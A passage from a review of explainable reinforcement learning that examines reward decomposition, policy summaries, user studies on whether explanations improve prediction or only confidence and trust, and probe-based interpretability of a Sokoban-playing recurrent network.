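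After screening, 127 people judged four agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 judged three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The driving agents earned different amounts for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. The Pac-Man agents gave different weights to normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

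Reward bars helped in both games, whichever way the program had chosen the moments (p below 0.02 in driving and below 0.001 in Pac-Man). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS beat random sampling only in Pac-Man. With bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall, although the combination had the highest average for two agents whose priorities were close together:

| What people saw | Correct on the speed-loving driver | Correct on the blue-ghost agent |
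|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments, reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The confidence intervals for these averages are wide, and the bars added almost nothing to HIGHLIGHTS for the blue-ghost agent. Septon and colleagues reasonably present these cases as a sign that the combination sometimes helps.

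The overall advantage of reward bars is less impressive than it looks, because the task was to identify the agent's priorities. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. The study is good evidence that people without training can read reward bars, but it didn't test whether they could predict what an agent would do or find where it would fail.

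Both games also used HRA. Septon and colleagues describe the bars as reflecting the agent's "true decision-making policy". This is right in one sense, because the agent chooses actions by adding up those numbers, but the numbers can be badly wrong as forecasts of what the agent will collect.

Showing what happens after an action is one way to check a forecast of its rewards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) force a driving agent to take its second-best action, let it follow its policy for seven more steps, and display the result beside what it actually did. In two user studies, people who saw both these outcomes and reward bars understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one.

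### Recent uses, and rewards that do not split

Reward decomposition needs rewards that separate into parts people understand. If a chess agent receives 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, a developer has nothing to split. Even when the parts exist, Huber and colleagues point out that developers have to design the agent and its reward function for this kind of explanation.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining. Its agent controls two pumps that keep water tanks at set levels. A language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns the error for each tank and the penalty for abrupt pumping separately. A simulator then runs the finished policy forward and adds up each part. Because the totals come from the simulator instead of the agent's learned predictions, they are a better forecast if the simulator is accurate, but they may differ from the estimates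 that shaped the agent's choice. The same simulation also shows when each reward arrives. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) instead gets this timing by learning separate predictions for each future step. On the damp strip, a breakdown by time would put the risk of the pit at the third move and the large treasure at the fourth.

Developers can also use the parts to change behaviour. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part by a weight before adding the parts up, so a weight of zero removes that reward from the decision. If the damp robot's pit part had a weight of 7, the robot would turn left in cell 1.

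*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading agent whose reward has 11 components, each logged at every step. Adding penalties did not consistently improve performance, which a developer could learn by switching components on and off. However, all the results come from the training data. The log splits the rewards the agent has received, not its Q-values, so an auditor could see which penalties a trade incurred but not what the agent expected from the trades it rejected.

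Policy summaries now cover teams of agents as well as single agents. In a user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), summaries that showed how agents coordinate helped participants answer questions about the team, though participants showed only a limited preference for these summaries in their ratings.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) replaced clips with text and found almost the reverse. A language model read descriptions of 50 episodes and summarized each agent's habits. Text can describe a pattern across many episodes, which addresses one weakness of HIGHLIGHTS, but it can also include invented patterns. One summary described an agent as often checking for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed it agreed. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent. Yet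 when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents. For one, a short-sighted agent looking for a key, participants who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

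## Whether explanations help people predict an agent or only raise their confidence

As Admoni and colleagues found with one of their text summaries, an explanation can raise people's confidence without making their answers more accurate.

Felt understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand an agent. Predictive understanding is the ability to correctly predict what the agent will do or identify what it is trying to do. Trust is willingness to rely on the agent, and neither kind of understanding guarantees that trust is calibrated to the agent's reliability. An operator could feel sure they understand the robot that always moves right, and predict its every move, yet trust it too much and leave it running on a wet floor.

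### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Most tests of predictive understanding ask people for the agent's next action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked for its goal instead, because agents learn to maximise reward over a whole episode and a single move can serve several goals. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

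- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for every step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal because someone debugging an agent has to recognise senseless behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

For each question, the 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation of the agent's decision at that point, and picked one of the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 1,600 answers.

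| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for the chosen action | 22.5% | 5 |

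Guessing would give 25%, and about five guessers in a hundred would get at least three right.

The clips probably did best because a goal becomes visible over time. A few seconds of video can show Ms. Pac-Man eating a pill and then chasing the ghosts, whereas a saliency map covers only one decision. A ghost could be bright on the map because the agent is trying to eat it, escape from it or run into it. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent trained to lose lives, 37 of 100 answers gave eating dots as the goal.

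People shown the reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because they identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time, which they could do just by noticing that its rewards were negative. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. People shown the next-action sentence identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 next-action questions, and this preference alone would have given 36% accuracy on that agent.

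Even with the clips, people were often wrong. Accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts but only 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People attributed a sensible goal to the life-losing agent in 55 of 100 answers.

The success of the clips is also weaker evidence for explanation than it looks, because a clip shows what the agent did but not why. Towers and colleagues didn't test ordinary footage of the agent playing on from the screen in the question, which might have worked just as well. Asking people to identify the agent's goal also suited the clip method and the reward forecast, both of which Towers had developed to explain long-term behaviour. If the question had been about the next action, the next-action sentence would have stated the answer and ranked first.

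Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that several participants were confused by the task or the explanations, that there were only four questions per method, and that the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. They add that the agents sometimes played badly, which makes a goal harder to recognise.

### High confidence in wrong answers

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table groups the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together, with the number of answers in brackets.

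| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Reward forecast | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| SARFA | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and 62% of those answers were wrong. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the clips. With the next-action sentence, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right, slightly fewer than guessing would produce.

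After each set of questions, people also rated how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The clips averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although people's accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The reward forecast had the lowest rating (3.01) but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation within any method between these ratings and how many goals a person identified.

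This is overconfidence in one's own answer rather than too much trust in the agent, but it can have a similar effect. A developer who is sure that an agent is collecting dots has little reason to keep looking for a fault.

### Explanations written by a language model

A more encouraging result comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. Their method needs only a record of the agent's states and actions, and a way to collect more:

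1. Use DAGGER to train a decision tree that imitates the agent.
2. Take the tests along the current state's path through the tree, which are a readable description of the policy near that state.
3. Turn the path into text with a template.
4. Give the text to a language model, along with a description of the environment, a few worked examples and the action to explain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, where there are an unexplored room and some rubble. If the decision path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring. If it also tests for rubble, the engineer may be on the way to clear it. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' policies by hand instead of training them, so they knew each agent's real intention in every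 state.

The path mattered because GPT-4, given an ambiguous state and a description of the task, tended to default to the explanation that the agent was trying to rescue people. When the agent was exploring instead, explanations based on the path identified its strategy in 18 of 20 cases. Explanations based on a list of recent states and actions, or on no record of behaviour, never did.

In the human test, 29 university students watched an agent and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The explanation came from the path method, from a language model given the list of states and actions, from the template without a language model, or from a human expert.

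Zhang and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of correct predictions for each incorrect one. The odds with path-based explanations were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, 14.2 times as high as with explanations based on the list, and 18.1 times as high as with the template. If a student would be right half the time without an explanation, these ratios imply that the student would be right 80% of the time with a path-based explanation, about 22% with one based on the list, and about 18% with the template. The list-based explanations and the template therefore seem to have made students' predictions worse.

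Students did not predict the next action significantly better or worse with the path-based explanations than with the expert's. The study had only 29 students, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation were equally good. When students compared the explanations directly, they clearly preferred the expert's.

Participants showed no significant preference between path-based and list-based explanations, despite the fourteenfold difference in odds. In interviews, some students said they noticed that a list-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of some other policy. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to which explanation would help them predict the agent.

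Students also weren't significantly more likely to mark an explanation as false when it contained a falsehood, though the odds were 1.62 times as high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people "cannot reliably detect hallucinations", meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact. But the standard error they report gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.3 to 10, so the students may have had no ability to detect falsehoods or quite a good one. The result is still a reason not to depend on readers to catch mistakes. False statements didn't significantly reduce prediction accuracy either, perhaps because a mistake about a distant room need not affect the next move.

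These results are more positive than those from Ms. Pac-Man partly because the task was easier. If people correctly learn from the explanation that the engineer is heading for the room to the east, the next move is usually obvious. A learned network would also be a harder test of the method, since the tree might imitate the network badly and the language model would then explain how the tree chooses actions rather than how the network does.

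In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested another risk, that a language model explains a familiar environment from memory. They asked three models to explain why agents had crashed in Lunar Lander, then removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the state. After the change, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were scored as less correct but no less helpful, while those by DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own, and one author checked the scores, but no users took part. Newer models may do better, but the experiment illustrates how an explanation can become less accurate and still seem helpful.

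### Why more trust is not the same as calibrated trust

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats trust calibration and self-reported trust as separate measures for user studies, but some researchers conflate them. *ReShap* (2026), which proposes a method for making policies readable, includes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch paired clips of the original and readable policies and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. These ratings measure trust, but they would measure calibration only if the researchers compared them with how good the decisions were.

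Suppose an operator working alone makes the right decision 70% of the time. The agent is right 90% of the time in ordinary conditions and 50% in unusual ones. At first the operator follows the agent in 60% of cases, whatever the conditions. After reading an explanation, the operator follows the agent in 80%.

| | Right in ordinary conditions | Right in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the agent 60% of the time | 82% | 58% |
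| Follows the agent 80% of the time | 86% | 54% |

If unusual conditions are rare, the extra trust improves the average result, but the operator does worse in the cases where human supervision matters most. To conclude that users are right to trust the agent more, a researcher would have to show that they had trusted it too little before, or that their trust rose mainly where the agent was reliable. The researcher would also have to show that people who give higher trust ratings rely on the agent more.

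*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) measured both performance and trust. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A second network runs backwards and generates a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the action the user wanted.

Researchers trained an agent to make coffee in a small game world. To make it fail, they kept the kitchen the same throughout training, then removed, moved or blocked an object. Seventy people watched four failures and had to identify which object had changed and how, from 16 possible combinations. The 37 who also saw generated pictures of what the agent had expected were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the other 33. The group that saw the pictures took about as long as the other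 group and reported a lower workload.

This is strong evidence that the pictures help people find the cause of a failure. The world model may not be needed, though, because a screenshot of the original kitchen might have revealed the change just as well. The participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do next.

People who saw the pictures were more satisfied and reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). Yet everyone had watched an agent fail all four times, and the explanation showed that a small change to the kitchen could make it fail. An operator who understood this should rely on the agent less in an unfamiliar kitchen. Participants may have been rating the error report instead of the agent, since one of the statements was "I am wary of the tool". Either way, Singh and colleagues' result doesn't show that the extra trust was justified.

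*CausalXRL* also measured both. Its eight participants had each played strategy games for more than seven years. Each answered one question with the causal graph and a different one without it. When they didn't have the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see attribution scores. All eight were right with the graph and four without it. So four people did better with the graph and none did worse, which would happen by chance about one time in eight if the graph made no difference. The paper calls the evidence exploratory.

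One of its sample questions is which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph shows this kind of relationship directly. The ratings for understanding and trust have no comparison group, so they show only that the experts liked the graphs. One expert said the arrows made them "feel more confident in predicting the agent's next moves", which is an opinion about their ability to predict those moves. Another misread a trade-off between two kinds of unit as a contradiction until the experimenter explained it.

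### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested explanations on professionals who might use such agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, however, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) say that saliency scores enhance trust but report no test with controllers. They computed the scores for an agent that steers one aircraft around a no-fly zone, and they interpret high scores for the zone's coordinates as awareness of danger. But the zone never moves in the simulation they describe, so the network could not have learned what difference its position makes.

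Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32. When two aircraft were on a collision course, a simulated assistant advised the controller how to turn one of them. Some of its advice imitated the controller's own habits, some imitated the group's, and some came from a reinforcement-learning agent that minimised detours while keeping the aircraft apart. The explanation was a line showing the new heading, that line plus a diagram of unsafe headings, or the line and diagram plus a sentence of text.

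Each controller handled 18 conflicts, covering every combination of advice and explanation twice. The researchers recorded whether the controllers accepted or changed the advice, how quickly they responded, and how they rated it. Controllers responded more positively to advice that matched their way of working, especially the distance they liked to keep between aircraft. The amount of explanation made no difference overall, but its effect depended on how well the advice matched the controller's preferences.

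Accepting advice is a behaviour, so acceptance is better evidence of reliance than a trust rating. But it doesn't measure calibrated trust, because controllers may accept advice just because it is familiar. A test of calibration would need to include some advice that a good controller should refuse.

A smaller study also suggests that more explanation isn't always better. In *Examining decision-making in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2024), 10 expert controllers and 11 students used a conflict-resolution algorithm with three levels of explanation. The paper concludes that explanations were not always necessary.

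*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports what controllers said while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together; neither agent learned its policy. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

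The controllers used this information to criticise the agents. They noticed that Hawk treated one aircraft catching up with another as a risk when their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They also complained that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that should already have returned to its own route. Their trust fell as they saw the same kind of mistake again.

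This is closer to calibrated trust than a general rise in ratings would be, because the controllers were responding to particular decisions. But Procter and colleagues collected opinions and didn't compare them with an independent measure of the agents' performance. They note that controllers may not trust a transparent and safe agent if the way it works doesn't meet their professional standards. In that case, the controllers might be rejecting a good agent, or they might have noticed something that the definition of safety leaves out.

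### Objective measures, and what ratings are still good for

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Ratings record opinions, depend on who answers and how the questions are worded, and often don't match the purpose of the explanation. For example, participants' satisfaction with an explanation isn't evidence that it helps developers find faults.

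The proposed debugging tests check whether people can predict the agent's next action, overall goal or next sub-goal, or identify a change to the state that would make it act differently. For teamwork, the proposed measures are how well people and agents complete a task together and how often they get in each other's way. Time taken is another measure for both, but it is noisy. None of the debugging tests requires people to repair the agent, which a developer eventually has to do.

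Each measure favours certain explanations. Next-action questions are easy to score, but people can often guess the answer, and researchers have to exclude explanations that name the action. Goal questions need several trained agents, and sub-goals have no agreed definition. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* adapted prediction questions to teams, asking people whether and when agents in a simulated rescue would do certain tasks. People answered more accurately with explanations that separated conditions certain to hold from uncertain ones.

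Gyevnar and Towers define an explanation as actionable if it can affect what people do. This definition is too broad because it would include the bad explanations in the search-and-rescue study, which probably made people's predictions worse. Their proposed tests are better than the definition because most of them have right and wrong answers. They also recommend a comparison group that sees no explanation, or only a sentence giving the next action. The SARFA maps in Ms. Pac-Man did no better than such a baseline.

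Evidence from outside reinforcement learning also counts against relying on satisfaction ratings. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group got useful explanations of the correct answers, another got empty ones that added no information, and a third got none. People found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying. In a later test without explanations, those who had seen useful ones made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones. The group given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than the group given none (p = 0.036), but its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073).

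The studies of agents differ in how much they measured beyond opinion:

| Study | Performance or behaviour | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Identifying the goal | Confidence, ease, understanding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting the next action | Preference between explanations |
| Singh and colleagues | Identifying the cause of a failure | Satisfaction, trust, workload |
| *CausalXRL* | Predicting what happens next | Understanding, satisfaction, trust |
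| *ReShap* | Working out the action from the readable policy | Trust |
| Westin and colleagues | Accepting or changing advice, response time | Agreement, understanding, workload |
| Procter and colleagues | None | Comments while watching |

None of these measures compares how often people relied on an agent when it was right with how often they did when it was wrong, so the table contains no direct evidence of calibrated trust.

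Ratings are still worth collecting because they can show that an explanation is too tiring to use, or that professionals will refuse an agent regardless of its test scores. Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to compare ratings with performance, because someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man study could detect overconfidence only because participants reported both which goal they thought the agent had and how sure they were.

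## Reading plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The people in those studies had to predict an agent's actions from its past behaviour or from an explanation. If an agent works out its later moves in advance, a researcher could read them from its activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs. Researchers have tried this in detail on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse.

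The player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure becomes obvious. Each standard level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layers run for three passes, called ticks, before each move. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the network has a memory. The training was model-free, meaning the developers gave the agent rewards but no simulator of the game and no procedure for searching through future moves.

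The agent nevertheless behaves as if it plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%. But on familiar levels, a large collection of rules of thumb can look like planning. If the agent does have a plan, a reviewer could predict its moves by reading the plan in advance, and could check for a push that makes the level unsolvable. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to work out which rule applies in each position.

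Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them.

### Training a probe to read the plan

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues chose two concepts, each with a value for every square of the board:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, the direction of its next arrival.
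- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, the direction of the next push.

The possible values are up, down, left, right and never. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and save each square's 32 numbers after the last tick before every move.
2. After each episode, label every square at every step with what the agent went on to do there.
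3. For each value k, fit a list of 32 weights, w_k, so that the score w_k · g is highest for the correct value, where g is the square's 32 numbers.
4. Test the probe on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

The smaller probe reads one square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values. A larger probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Neither is big enough to solve a Sokoban level, so if a probe predicts well, the network must have done most of the computation. As a baseline, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the board.

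Accuracy would be misleading here because a box probe that always predicted "never" would be right for roughly nine squares in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five values. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct) and recall (the share of that value's true cases that the probe finds). A probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1 of only about 0.19. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

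| Concept | Squares read | Network's activations | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach | 9 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 9 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Reading nine squares instead of one helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the network. This suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The one-square baseline is easy to beat, though, because its only input is what is on that square. The gap between it and the probes shows that the network has combined information from across the board, but not how.

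The team drew the predictions as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans often contained small mistakes, mainly about how the agent would walk between pushes. Taufeeque's team trained a separate DRC and probed it on harder levels, where the box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

### Why a probe is not enough

Suppose the robot on the strip has a network in which one number copies the floor sensor, but no later layer uses that number. A probe could read it and predict perfectly when the robot will turn left. But if someone changed the number from "wet" to "dry", the robot would still turn left. A probe shows only that the information is present, so to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

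Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar probe that predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 of 0.74. But changing the activations to alter the probe's prediction had the intended effect on the agent in only 5.5% of cases.

### Changing the plan and watching the agent

Bush and colleagues also use a probe's weights to edit the plan. To make a square represent the value k, they add w_k to the square's 32 numbers, which raises the score for k.

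They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" weights along the short route at every step, and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off that way. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent chose where to walk, and in another 200 it chose where to push a box. Each set consisted of rotations and reflections of 25 designs. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

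| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. The 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 is therefore modest evidence, while the layer 3 results are strong evidence.

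The team also tried to make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, a box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target seals the corridor. Without waiting time, the agent solved none of these levels. When the researchers edited its plan to include walking into the corridor, or pushing the near box out of the way, it solved levels it otherwise failed. A random disturbance is a less plausible explanation for this improvement, but the result depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing only the box's direction did no better than using random weights.

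Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on ordinary hard levels, with 24,000 interventions. Their formula makes the smallest change to the activations h that brings a value's score up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weights for that value. Editing the box plan changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box. For the agent's own path, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

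The near-perfect control over the agent's route in Bush's levels did not carry over to hard puzzles. Later work suggests this is because the plan for the agent's path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. When the team stopped intervening, the network usually abandoned the poor plan and made a better one. That fits the idea that the network keeps planning as it plays, but it also makes editing a plan an unreliable way to control the agent.

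### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

A probe combines 32 numbers and doesn't show how the network produced them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that mechanism by examining the network one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers, followed across the whole board. Three layers have 96 channels in total, and the team inspected every one by hand.

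Many channels could be interpreted without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. The team labelled 20 channels for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the path channels. Another 8 hold the next action and 8 mark objects such as targets, which leaves 21 without a label. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. These separate time ranges let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

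To check the labels, the team erased the values a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

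The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from its neighbours' values. In a row with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, weights that detect objects switch on "box right" at square 1 and at square 4, where a push to the right would put the box on the target. A forward kernel then copies the activation from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel copies it from square 4 to square 3. The route is now complete, with "box right" switched on at squares 1 to 4.

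Other kernels make the route turn, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another branch can grow. To test this, the team made the negative values positive where part of a plan was about to fade. The neighbouring part survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

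When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues thought the network's planning resembled a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, because they could find no value attached to each competing plan. The path channels weaken that objection, since how strongly a route is activated helps determine whether the network chooses it.

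But that strength doesn't measure the route's length. The 2025 team loaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they connect first, not because it compares lengths. Someone who had only watched it play would probably have predicted the opposite. But the setup was very artificial, because an ordinary game wouldn't start with half-finished routes in the network's memory.

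### Boards larger than those in training

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its output layer accepts no other size. In 2024, Taufeeque's team replaced that layer with probes that read the next action. The modified network chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. It solved 64 of 484 levels from public collections larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. But it solved a simple zigzag level only at sizes up to 15 by 15, and waiting longer did not help on larger versions.

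Behavioural tests had found this failure without explaining it. The 2025 team looked at the path channels and saw that activations fade as a route gets longer. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The training boards had never required weights strong enough for longer routes.

The team then multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, without any retraining. The network now solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of another level that it had previously managed only at 20 by 20. On much larger boards the plan faded again. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a network at 1.4 stuck in a loop with chaotic activations.)

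This is good evidence that fading plans caused the failures, because a change based on that diagnosis fixed them. It is weaker evidence that the path-channel kernels are the whole cause, since strengthening only those kernels worked less well than strengthening all the weights that update the memory.

### What this adds to validation

Knowing how the agent plans helps a tester choose levels where it is likely to fail. A plan spreads only a few squares per tick, so the agent should make more mistakes when the reason to avoid a move is far away. Bush and colleagues tested this with corridors of different lengths. The agent solved at least half the levels without any waiting time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14. A test set with only short corridors would have made the agent look safe. In their examples with long corridors, the probe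 also showed the fatal push in the plan before the agent had moved.

Reading the plan can also explain behaviour that looks like a fault. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved about 60% faster per step while it circled. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. In at least 60% of levels, replacing a circle with the same amount of waiting left the agent's next 30 steps unchanged. So the agent mostly walks in circles to gain time to plan. A developer who penalised circling more heavily might make the agent push boxes too soon.

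None of this verifies the agent's behavior. A probe's F1 score doesn't measure how many fatal pushes an alarm based on it would catch, and early plans are often provisional, so the alarm would sometimes sound for pushes that the agent was about to drop anyway. The mechanistic account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no reason that the 2025 team could identify. A validator would especially want to understand this sensitivity, because it makes success on one level weaker evidence of success on a nearly identical one.

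The work took several papers and an inspection of all 96 channels, which is a lot of effort for a network with only about 1.29 million weights. Repeating it should take less effort, because Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic labelling method to find the same structures in four more networks. But those networks had the same design and played the same game.

Even a correct account of an algorithm inside a network may not predict what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network represents future moves. They applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would have produced. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the full network gave a different one. The network's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but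 its later layers had shifted towards safer moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice.

When the team edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. A validator who had found the look-ahead and investigated no further would have overestimated the program. A validator could make the same mistake in Sokoban if an unlabelled part of the network sometimes overrides the plan.

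### Robots, and AI agents that do the analysis

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have led to better performance. The stronger Sokoban weights did improve performance, but Sokoban is also a narrow task.

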